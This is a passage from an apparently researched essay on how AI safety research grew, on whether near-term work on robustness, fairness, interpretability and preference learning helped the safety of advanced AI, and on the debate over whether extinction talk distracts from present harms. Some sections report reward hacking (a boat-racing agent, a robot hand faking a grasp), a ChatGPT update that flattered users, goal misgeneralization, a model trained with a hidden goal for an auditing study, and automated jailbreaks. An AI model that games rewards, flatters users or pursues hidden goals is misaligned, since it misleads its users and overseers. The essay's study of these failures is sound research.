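The fall from 73 papers to 50 is consistent with researchers changing subject, but Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain it. Output fell at all the largest contributors, including DeepMind, OpenAI and FHI, and most of the drop was in conference papers. The pandemic might have been responsible, but conference papers on policy and forecasting increased in the same year. The organisations may also not have heard yet about everything their researchers had published in 2020. Some researchers may have started posting results online instead of submitting them to conferences. That would fit the bottom row, but Riedel and Deibel chose posts too haphazardly for those figures to mean much.

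A similar apparent decline shows up in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, which describes a large collection of alignment articles. The number on the main preprint server seemed to fall in recent years, but the researchers traced this to a fault in their data and corrected it. They found rapid growth on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. The full paper, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), concludes that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. The apparent drop in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that people were leaving the field.

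Counting by motive has problems too. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", pointed out in the comments on another copy of the post, *TAI safety bibliographic database*, that the list included a fairly full set of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness but left out very similar work from universities. It included one paper by Dan Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors but omitted another of his from the same year without them, which had four times as many citations.

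Riedel replied that he would drop most of the DeepMind papers as well. This did not satisfy Steinhardt, who asked him to suppose that a few people at MIRI worked on verifying neural networks and the rest of the field ignored them. Their papers would probably qualify as long-term safety. But when university researchers made real progress on verification and others followed, the same kind of work no longer qualified, because it seemed likely to have happened anyway. This rule makes long-term safety always look small, because it excludes each topic once that topic succeeds. Riedel accepted that an ideal database would also include notable early papers, but neither he nor Deibel had the technical knowledge to identify them, and the database was a side project.

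### Critch's scores

In 2020 Andrew Critch, who had helped organise the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, gave ten research areas neglect scores for 2015 and 2020 and predicted their scores for 2030, with 10 meaning extreme neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
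| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The other four areas were human-robot interaction, reinforcement learning with several agents, accountability, and algorithms for group decisions. Critch thought that all ten had become less neglected, and their average neglect score fell from 6.5 to 4.6.

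Critch's reasons mostly concern who wanted the results. Advertisers had always needed to model people's preferences, and interest in teaching preferences to agents grew as reinforcement learning became popular. Technology companies can't sell products that fail in new surroundings, so they will always pay for robustness. Fairness was relatively neglected in 2015 but attracted a lot of excitement by 2020. Critch expected companies to invest in interpretability because their own developers would need to understand the systems they were building.

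Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI had pursued since 2013, had no such customers. Critch estimated that MIRI's small staff made about half of the world's progress in it, and university work on it had hardly grown.

These scores don't separate near-term from long-term work. Preference learning, for example, includes the experiments in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human judgements, which researchers ran partly because they worried about advanced AI. By 2020, long-term safety would seem barely neglected to someone who had that kind of research in mind, but almost as neglected as before to someone thinking of decision theory.

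Critch's neglect scores also reflect both how small an area was and how much he thought it needed more people. He scored human-robot interaction 4 for 2020 because he wanted nearly everyone in AI to take it up, but said he would have given it 3 based on size alone. He likewise called interpretability neglected relative to its value, which is how it could score 6 in 2020, right after Juric and colleagues had found it to be the main source of growth. His scores are informed opinions about where more people were needed, and are not much use as a measure of size.

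Critch also objected to using "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction. He argued that the phrase covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligence in ordinary English, and would probably keep that broad meaning. He understood the appeal of a broad term that united a coalition, but he did not want researchers to assume that progress on "safety" meant progress against extinction. By 2020, at least one person inside the long-term community took it for granted that the meaning of "safety" had widened.

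### Conference papers since 2020

Better counts exist from about 2019 on, because language models can now classify every paper at a conference by its abstract. This avoids some problems with keywords. For example, "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two medical images, and a model can usually distinguish the two from context.

In *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly study how safety and ethics researchers treat harm to Black people, but their counts are also relevant to whether long-term safety became less neglected. They defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding very capable systems, giving them the right goals, and preventing misuse, loss of control or a catastrophe. They classed work on discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and put work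 on the robustness of ordinary systems in a separate reliability category.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Safety, narrowly defined | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Safety papers began to outnumber ethics papers in 2025. Most of the rise in safety papers came late, with 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The number of ethics papers also grew, somewhat faster than the conferences did.

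A separate count of three of the same conferences found similar growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3 percent of accepted papers), 26 in 2020 and 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), with one of the three conferences still to come that year. The two counts differ more on topics. More than half of the 34 safety papers from 2020 in Silva and Oduro's data were about understanding how models work, while adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the other count from 2020 to 2022. Both teams used language models from the same company to read titles and abstracts, so the difference probably comes from their definitions.

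"Narrowly defined" safety is still not the same as long-term technical safety. Silva and Oduro counted work on fooling an image classifier as reliability, and work on fooling a chatbot as safety, so a researcher who switched from one to the other after 2022 would be newly counted under safety while doing much the same work. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Some of the topics closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn are nearly absent. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years were mainly about deceptive models, controlling models that might be working against their users, testing for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons.

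### Six papers and eight papers

A research area's share of safety papers can fall sharply even when its number of papers doesn't. Agent foundations had 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

The number of agent foundations papers at the ten conferences rose by a third. Their share of safety research fell by a factor of nearly 30 because the rest of the field grew much faster, mostly due to the popularity of language models. Their share of all papers at the conferences fell by about half, from roughly 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 2,500. The number of papers matters most to a student choosing a subject, while the share of all AI research matters most to a donor who wants the theory ready before advanced AI arrives.

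The numbers are also so small that if Silva and Oduro's classifier had put two of the 2020 papers in another category, the share that year would have been under 12 percent. Conferences are a poor place to look for work on this subject, because MIRI kept much of its work private and many others posted theirs on forums.

### How the definition changes the answer

The year 2020 is the easiest to compare, because several of the counts cover it.

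| What counts as safety research | Papers in 2020 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations at ten conferences | 6 | Silva and Oduro |
| Safety of highly capable systems, at three conferences | 26 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
| Safety of highly capable systems, at ten conferences | 34 | Silva and Oduro |
| Technical papers motivated by transformative AI | 82 | Riedel and Deibel |
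| The same, with blog and forum posts | 161 | Riedel and Deibel |
| Anything in a broad definition that includes fairness | Several thousand, judging by a yearly average of 7,500 from 2018 to 2023 | ETO |

The same effect appears when two teams label the same papers. Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had used a wider definition of safety in their study of which safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro's first screening labeled only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and most of the rest as ethics. The two teams agreed much more closely on what counted as ethics.

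By 2020, safety broadly defined was already a sizeable field, too large to call neglected in absolute terms, but a narrow definition covered only a few dozen papers a year at the main conferences.

Measuring relative neglect also requires a figure for AI research as a whole. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The 2014 count covers only four of the conferences, because one did not meet that year. Those four had 5,279 papers in 2020, according to Silva and Oduro's data, so they grew about 4.4-fold in six years, and long-term safety research had to grow as much to keep its share.

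The share of AI researchers working on long-term technical safety may have risen or fallen slightly before 2020, but there is no sign of a large change. Spending on this work nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016 alone. For staff, the best source is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists 70 technical safety groups. Five of them existed by 2014, eleven more appeared by 2020, and the rest are more recent. Its fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year would triple the number of researchers in six years, which is less than 4.4 times. But the analysis uses each group's 2025 size for earlier years too, which makes growth look slower than it was.

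Long-term technical safety clearly became less neglected after 2020. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted safety papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder, which leaves out many people who do similar work for other reasons. It found such a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and for 150 of the 954 it could examine in 2026. Papers connected with the older safety community therefore rose from about 0.2 to about 1.3 percent of all accepted papers, but fell from more than half to about a sixth of safety papers.

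### Which explanation fits?

The evidence is hardest to reconcile with the idea that many researchers left long-term work for other subjects. If they had, long-term work should have shrunk, and no count shows that it did, apart from the unexplained dip in 2020. Work on value alignment grew from almost nothing, new groups opened, and several people who left FHI and MIRI joined the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Within long-term safety, researchers did move from the mathematics of idealised agents towards experiments with neural networks. This shift helps to explain why agent foundations stayed so small, but the researchers who moved were still trying to make advanced AI safe.

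The term "safety" certainly came to cover more kinds of research, and it would be hard to explain the growth from a few dozen papers a year to several thousand without that change. But the broader definition can't explain all of the growth, because long-term work also increased.

The best explanation is that adversarial robustness, fairness, privacy and long-term safety grew side by side, at very different speeds, each with its own funders and its own reasons to exist. Once people used "AI safety" more broadly, these areas looked like one field in which the original concern seemed to be fading. Ethics and safety continued to grow side by side after 2020, with ethics growing roughly as fast as the conferences and safety growing much faster.

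Paper counts are a seriously limited test because they record only what people did. Some students who entered machine learning in 2017 with an interest in safety chose adversarial examples, and a few of them might have chosen long-term problems if that easier topic had not been available. Long-term safety could therefore have grown and still missed out on some researchers, and paper counts cannot measure how many.

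### The count that nobody has made

No dataset measures long-term technical safety consistently from 2014 to 2020, the years in which it became respectable. Juric and colleagues cover most of those years, but their keywords mix long-term and near-term work. Riedel and Deibel start in 2016 because many organisations had no complete records before then. The observatory's published totals start in 2017, and the two conference counts start in 2019 and 2020. Joining these series would be a mistake, because a change of definition alone could produce a jump between them.

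Part of the gap would be easy to fill by running the public classifier behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* on the papers that Coakley and colleagues have already collected from five conferences back to 2014. This would apply a single definition to the whole period. The numbers would be very small, though, if 2019 had only nine such papers at three conferences. Most early work appeared in workshops, technical reports and blog posts, and some of it stayed inside companies or at MIRI, where nobody outside could count it.

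## Did work on near-term problems help with the safety of advanced AI?

Some near-term work helped, but less than the growth in papers would suggest. Research on adversarial examples taught people how to test safeguards, though few of its defences carried over to language models. Interpretability research has produced some useful ways of examining advanced systems, and fairness research may have made later regulation easier. By contrast, researchers who worried about advanced AI developed the method of learning from human preferences, and companies then built products with it.

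The answer affects how neglected long-term safety was. Suppose 30 people study the control of advanced AI and 500 study near-term problems. If a tenth of the larger group's work also helps to control advanced AI, it adds the equivalent of 50 researchers, more than the 30 who work on the problem deliberately. If a hundredth helps, it adds the equivalent of 5. Nobody has measured this fraction, so the debate has mostly been about how particular results could help.

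### Goodfellow's argument

Goodfellow (2017) made the most direct case that work on near-term problems would help with the safety of advanced AI. In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, he told the Aligned AI workshop that anyone who wants to guarantee safety through alignment probably has to solve adversarial robustness first.

Designers cannot write down everything people want, so they may train a neural network to predict human approval and use its output as an agent's reward. Someone who makes an adversarial example searches for an input that pushes a network's output in a chosen direction. An agent that maximises its reward searches in much the same way, so it could find inputs that its reward function wrongly scores highly, even if nobody is attacking it. Goodfellow pointed out that recognising an airplane is just a human preference about how to label pictures, and a program that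 maximises a classifier's "airplane" score can end up with a picture of something else. Sören Mind (2017) had made the same connection in an online comment two months earlier.

This is Goodhart's law again, with predicted approval as the measure that becomes a target. For example, suppose an assistant could give 10,000 different answers to a question, and their real quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 12. The assistant looks at a random sample of the answers and gives the one that scores highest.

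| Answers the assistant looks at | Chance that they include the worthless one | Average real quality of the answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

Searching harder gives better answers at first, but beyond a certain point it mostly makes the assistant more likely to find a flaw in the reward model. A reward model that is right 99.99 percent of the time can therefore be good enough for a weak agent but useless for a strong one.

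One possible safeguard is to make agents cautious when they are unsure what people want, like the robot that avoids lava because its designers never mentioned it. Goodfellow objected that this works only if the agent knows when to be unsure. Networks are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs that they label correctly, so the worthless answer could get a score of 12 without making the agent cautious. The objection is most convincing when the estimate of confidence also comes from a neural network.

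### Why altered pictures might not matter

An image classifier has no goals, so its mistaking a slightly altered panda for a gibbon is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would deceive people or resist being switched off. Goodfellow conceded part of this. He said small changes to pictures were not the real problem, and that researchers interested in alignment should study the inputs a reward-maximising agent would actually reach. Most papers on adversarial examples continued to focus on small changes. Goodfellow also presented two promising defences in his talk, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke one of them about two months later.

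The game of Go provides some evidence that a superintelligent system could fall for such simple tricks, which some people doubt. In 2022 a team that included Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Amateurs could easily beat the team's program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Great skill at a task evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, at least in current systems.

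Whether a weakness is dangerous depends on which system has it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes the main system from the helper models that people use to train or check it, such as a reward model. If the main system can exploit a flawed helper, it may learn the wrong goals. If the main system has the right goals, it would not necessarily be dangerous even if outsiders could sometimes fool it, and it might even be able to fix its own weaknesses. The essay supports Goodfellow's concern about reward functions, but gives less reason to work on every classifier.

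An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow a partner who knew the order, and it learned to do so. When the researchers replaced the partner with one who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points. It still moved skilfully, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order. The paper classes this as a kind of robustness failure, which links robustness to goals more directly than altered pictures do. But making a classifier resist tiny changes to pixels would not have prevented it.

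### Critch's argument from regulation

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that near-term research could help even if none of its methods carried over to advanced AI. He expected governments and the public to make more and more demands of AI companies, first that their systems be fair and eventually that their systems not endanger humanity. Lawmakers usually demand only what looks technically possible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is harder if someone has already published a method that works. Researchers can therefore make a future demand credible by starting on the solution early, so long as they don't exaggerate how complete it is.

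Critch thought that fairness and interpretability researchers were already doing this, and that their success would make it more normal to regulate AI at all. He welcomed the GDPR for a similar reason. Whatever its faults, it had settled that European governments would regulate companies' use of data, so people could move on to debating how. He also hoped that work on accountability would lead researchers to ask why technology companies themselves were so unaccountable. A drug company needed permission and outside inspections to develop a dangerous virus, but a technology company could develop a dangerous algorithm in private without anything similar.

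Critch rated how much further work in each area would help to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad. He gave accountability and interpretability 8 out of 10, algorithms for group decisions 7, fairness 6, agent foundations 3, and preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 each. He thought companies would use progress in those last two areas mainly to release products sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties. The low scores were provocative on a forum devoted to alignment, and he apologised in case they offended anyone.

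Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2017 preference experiments, disagreed in the comments. Critch had assumed that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better research could make the released product more reliable. For example, if a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, a breakthrough in robustness might lead it to release one with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of 5 for each. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that his simpler model was roughly right.

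Christiano also defended alignment more directly. He argued that the results could be very bad if AI systems become much more competent than people and try to do things nobody wants, so it should help if developers can control what their systems try to do. Critch was more worried about what happens when many systems interact, each serving a different user or company, because better control of each one might only make them compete harder.

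Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, used Critch's own argument to defend preference learning and robustness. If a government demanded that chatbots never trick people into thinking they are human, developers would have to teach a chatbot what counts as a trick, which requires something like preference learning. They would also have to make sure it behaves properly in new situations, which requires robustness. This is a good objection, because a demand is not very credible if nobody can build a system that meets it. Daniel Filan questioned a different part of Critch's argument, pointing out that demands for regulation can be unjust or protect established companies from competitors.

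Later events fit Critch's argument but don't prove it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 mainly to deal with risks to people's safety and rights, and by 2024 the law also contained rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Adding those rules was easier because the law was already in progress. However, legislators added them around the time ChatGPT became popular, and they might have done so even if there had been no research on fairness.

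### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues tried to join the two agendas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Their co-authors John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had both worked on "Concrete Problems". The paper divides the subject into robustness, monitoring (which includes detecting unusual inputs and hidden behaviour), alignment, and using machine learning to make the surrounding world safer, for example by improving computer security.

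Goodfellow's argument links two of the research areas in the paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors. If one neural network represents human values and another is trained to maximise the score the first one gives it, the second can raise its score by exploiting the first one's mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore wanted learned reward functions to be adversarially robust. They also gave a simpler example of the same failure, in which an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They criticised the usual research on robustness for concentrating on small changes to images, and suggested studying visible changes and attacks that the designers had not seen before.

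Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left the risk of extinction implicit. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had either hinted at existential risks or called them "permanent catastrophe". He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and did not think philosophical arguments would persuade them. He hoped to attract them with interesting problems and the prestige of solving those problems.

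The strategy resembles that of "Concrete Problems", but Hendrycks was more open about it. Its drawback is that researchers who don't know why a problem is on the list may solve an easier version that doesn't help make advanced AI safer. Hendrycks later co-wrote a follow-up for people who already worried about existential risk. The follow-up rates adversarial robustness as highly important but no longer very neglected, and lists the narrow focus of research on it as one criticism.

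### From a backflip to ChatGPT

The reward model in the 2017 preference experiments learned to predict which of two clips a person would choose. If it gives clip A a score of r(A) and clip B a score of r(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to match people's choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores. The backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. The experiments also produced an early case of the problem Goodfellow described. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

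*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed a way to extend the method to more capable agents. When a task became too hard for people to judge, they would get help from agents they had already trained in the same way. Meanwhile, OpenAI was applying the basic method to language models, first to control their style and then to summarise Reddit posts. In early 2022 it described InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same method, and other companies soon trained their chatbots in similar ways. Some later replaced many of the human judgements with those of another model.

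Critch predicted in 2020 that preference learning would take off. He was also right that it would help companies release products. GPT-3 had been available for two years without becoming nearly as popular as ChatGPT, which was trained with the method. But preference learning also gave developers a practical way to make a model refuse harmful requests, which supports Christiano's view. Nobody can say for certain whether people would be safer if the method had come later, because companies would probably have found another way to make language models useful.

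Goodfellow's warning about reward models turned out to be right. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model to stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the small model's score for its output kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

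Companies have mostly dealt with this by limiting the search. They penalise a model for moving too far from how it behaved before this training, or collect new human judgements when the old reward model stops being reliable. They seem to have made little use of the defences that researchers developed for image classifiers, so Goodfellow's diagnosis has carried over much better than his field's remedies. Limiting the search is also only a partial answer for an agent that people want to be very capable.

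### Looking inside models

At the same 2017 conference, Krakovna gave a talk on how interpretability could help with long-term safety. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, she suggested checking whether an agent had an internal representation of its off-switch and used that representation when making decisions. Most interpretability researchers at the time had more ordinary aims, such as explaining why a classifier had given a particular label. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image turned out to be unreliable, because they gave almost the same result even for a network with random parameters.

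Hendrycks's 2022 follow-up was sceptical about the whole area, which had plenty of money and people but had repeatedly failed to meet its own goals, such as using its tools to find behaviour that someone else had hidden in a model.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Interpretability was one of several methods that helped, along with searching the training data, so the test does not show that looking inside a model is enough. In the same month, a group at DeepMind said it would do less work on one of the most popular interpretability methods because simpler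 methods were better at detecting harmful requests.

Interpretability research has contributed to long-term safety, but it is only partly an example of near-term work carrying over. Chris Olah and his colleagues developed many of the basic ideas by studying individual units in image classifiers, and several of them later moved to Anthropic and applied the same approach to language models. Olah had helped write "Concrete Problems", so he was already involved in safety research, and it was hardly an accident that his work proved useful to it. Research on explaining medical or financial decisions seems to have contributed much less.

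### Robustness and the misuse of language models

Robustness became more relevant to serious risks once models could help people commit serious crimes. If a chatbot could give a terrorist useful information, its safeguards have to work against people who are trying to get round them. In 2023 a team that included Carlini showed that automated attacks related to those on image classifiers could defeat the safeguards of several leading chatbots. Researchers who had spent years breaking defences already knew that a safeguard should be tested against attackers who understand how it works. This way of testing was probably the most useful contribution of research on adversarial examples.

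The defences were harder to reuse. Many of the best results have come from separate programs that filter what goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such filters reduced the success rate of automated attacks on one of its models from 86 to 4.4 percent. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test based on government rules for AI, models without this protection scored between 0.17 and 0.89. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their makers' filters blocked the requests before they reached the models. Filters can protect the public from misuse of a company's service, but they don't change the model's goals. They also offer little protection once a company publishes a model's parameters, because users can then run the model without the filters.

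### Do safety tests measure safety?

Safety scores may improve just because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chatbots a single capability score by combining its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71 percent). They then checked whether safety tests, all scored so that higher means safer, ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

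| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people or an AI judge like a chatbot's answers (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Accuracy on difficult natural photographs | 98% |
| Resistance to small deliberate changes to photographs | −42% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Lack of bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
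| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for making weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

The two tests with photographs compared image classifiers by their ordinary accuracy. Capability tests correlate with one another at about 68 percent on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly adds little new information. Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Ren and his co-authors use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, and they recommend working on problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

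By this standard, much of the work on bias and deliberate attacks was about something distinct from capability, while work on pleasing users mostly was not. But a test with a low correlation is not necessarily relevant to advanced AI, or, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, even a good test. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. That goes too far, because tests of how much people like a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of whether a future agent would pursue hidden goals, which was the theorists' main concern. Hendrycks co-wrote the study, and its results suited the approach he had recommended since 2021.

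Later studies also find that more capable models are not reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that how readily models used simulated dangerous tools had little relation to their general capability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about people's rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

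Other follow-ups raise doubts about the tests themselves. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests for AI agents. In one, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models, because the usual scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Changing the formula could almost eliminate the link between safety scores and capability. They had also found that models that did well on one safety test tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

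Ren and colleagues used 26 chatbots, so some of their figures could also change with a different selection. But later work supports their warning about a popular bias test called BBQ. They found that one version of it mostly measured capability (77 percent), although BBQ's designers had included that version only for comparison. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a new model.

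## Did concern about present harms compete with concern about advanced AI?

Concern about present harms and concern about advanced AI competed for news coverage and places on political agendas. Before 2020 they competed much less for money and researchers, because they mostly attracted different donors and different people. Still, many people who studied discrimination thought that talk of superintelligence was drawing resources away from people AI was already harming. Some people who worried about superintelligence feared instead that research meant to prevent a catastrophe would shift to more ordinary problems.

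### The distraction argument

Kate Crawford made the best-known version of the complaint in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, the year before her NIPS keynote on bias. She wrote that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", meaning the sexism and racism that developers were building into software. She added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that a superintelligent predator might be the biggest threat to them, but people who already faced bias were in danger now.

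That October, Crawford made the argument to scientists. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, she and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

Even if the danger from advanced AI is real, it could easily receive more than its share of money, researchers and public attention. These are limited, and a dramatic risk has advantages in the competition for them that are unrelated to how likely it is. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI unless everyone else does first, so extinction is the one AI risk that threatens them as much as anybody. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) points out that talk of extinction also benefits companies by making their products sound powerful, which helps them recruit staff and attract investors. People whom a court or an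 employer has misjudged have much less influence over donors and newspapers.

The argument became much more common in 2023, after FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and many leading researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms first shifted resources and legislators' attention. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises.

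There was also personal resentment. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes ethics researchers who had struggled for years to get attention and funding. Some had lost their jobs after raising concerns at companies that later invested heavily in alignment.

### The opposite worry

Among people who worried about advanced AI, the greater fear was that near-term work would replace long-term work within AI safety. Few of them thought that fairness researchers were taking their money. For example, a donor who published yearly reviews of the field wrote in 2017 that MIRI's partial turn towards machine learning had been a mistake. The donor valued MIRI's mathematics because hardly anyone would do it unless they were worried about advanced AI. The donor also thought FLI's 2018 grants were more valuable on average than its first round, which had included many projects on less advanced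 systems.

Others worried about language. When someone suggested winning over machine learning researchers by talking about "accidents", a commenter replied that the researchers might agree while thinking only of driverless cars. People worried about advanced AI would then seem less strange, but only because two different issues had been confused. This fear seems reasonable, since researchers in the 2019 survey ranked unsafe driverless cars among the most important problems.

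Some people went further and thought near-term problems were trivial by comparison. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced this view to a principle of equality. If all lives count equally and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, a small chance of losing the whole future can outweigh much present suffering. Baum found it ironic that the same principle leads other people to oppose racial bias. By 2023, people who held this view usually compared working on near-term problems to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

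### Two growing pies

Viktoriya Krakovna was tired of hearing that superintelligence was a distraction from some real problem. In January 2018, she asked in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) what immediate and longer-term work could be competing for, and considered media attention, funding and talent.

Krakovna saw little competition for funding. Open Philanthropy and Musk paid for much of the work on advanced AI because they cared about advanced AI in particular, and would probably not have given the money to other safety research. FLI's first grant programme had even paid for some work on current legal and economic problems. She concluded that there were "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", rather than one fixed pie to divide.

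How much money AI safety took from research on discrimination depends on how much of its funding would otherwise have gone there. Apart from its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy awarded about $13 million for AI safety in 2017. If 1 percent of that would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination, the loss was about $130,000. This is a tiny share of Open Philanthropy's budget, but it could matter a lot to a small group. The Ford Foundation's 2019 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, was only about $210,000.

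There is no direct evidence of such a loss, and Open Philanthropy, which funded work on long-term risk, also supported a doctoral student who worked on fairness through its fellowships. Later grants also fit Krakovna's account. In August 2023, a few months after extinction became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. In November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend over $200 million on AI's present harms. Funding clearly did not collapse, though nobody knows what the foundations would have given if people had talked less about extinction.

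Krakovna's argument is weaker for companies, universities and governments, because she discussed only donors who had already chosen a cause. Google, for example, sponsored the first FAT\* conference and owned DeepMind. A manager there who could hire one more person might well have had to choose between a specialist in bias and one in alignment. Companies published too little about this spending for outsiders to tell how often that happened.

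She also thought that the number of researchers leaving other work for advanced AI safety was negligible. She argued that people who care mainly about social justice are more likely to study biased algorithms, while those who care mainly about the far future are more likely to study superintelligence. Krakovna worked on long-term safety herself, so she had a reason to play down the conflict, but the numbers support her claim. The four main technical safety groups had 11 to 14 researchers in total at the end of 2016, while more than 450 people took part in the first FAT\* conference in early 2018. Even if all the safety researchers would otherwise have studied fairness, which is very unlikely, the fairness community would have grown by only about 3 percent.

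The present is harder to judge because safety research is now large enough to affect other fields, though ethics research is also still growing.

### Places on the agenda

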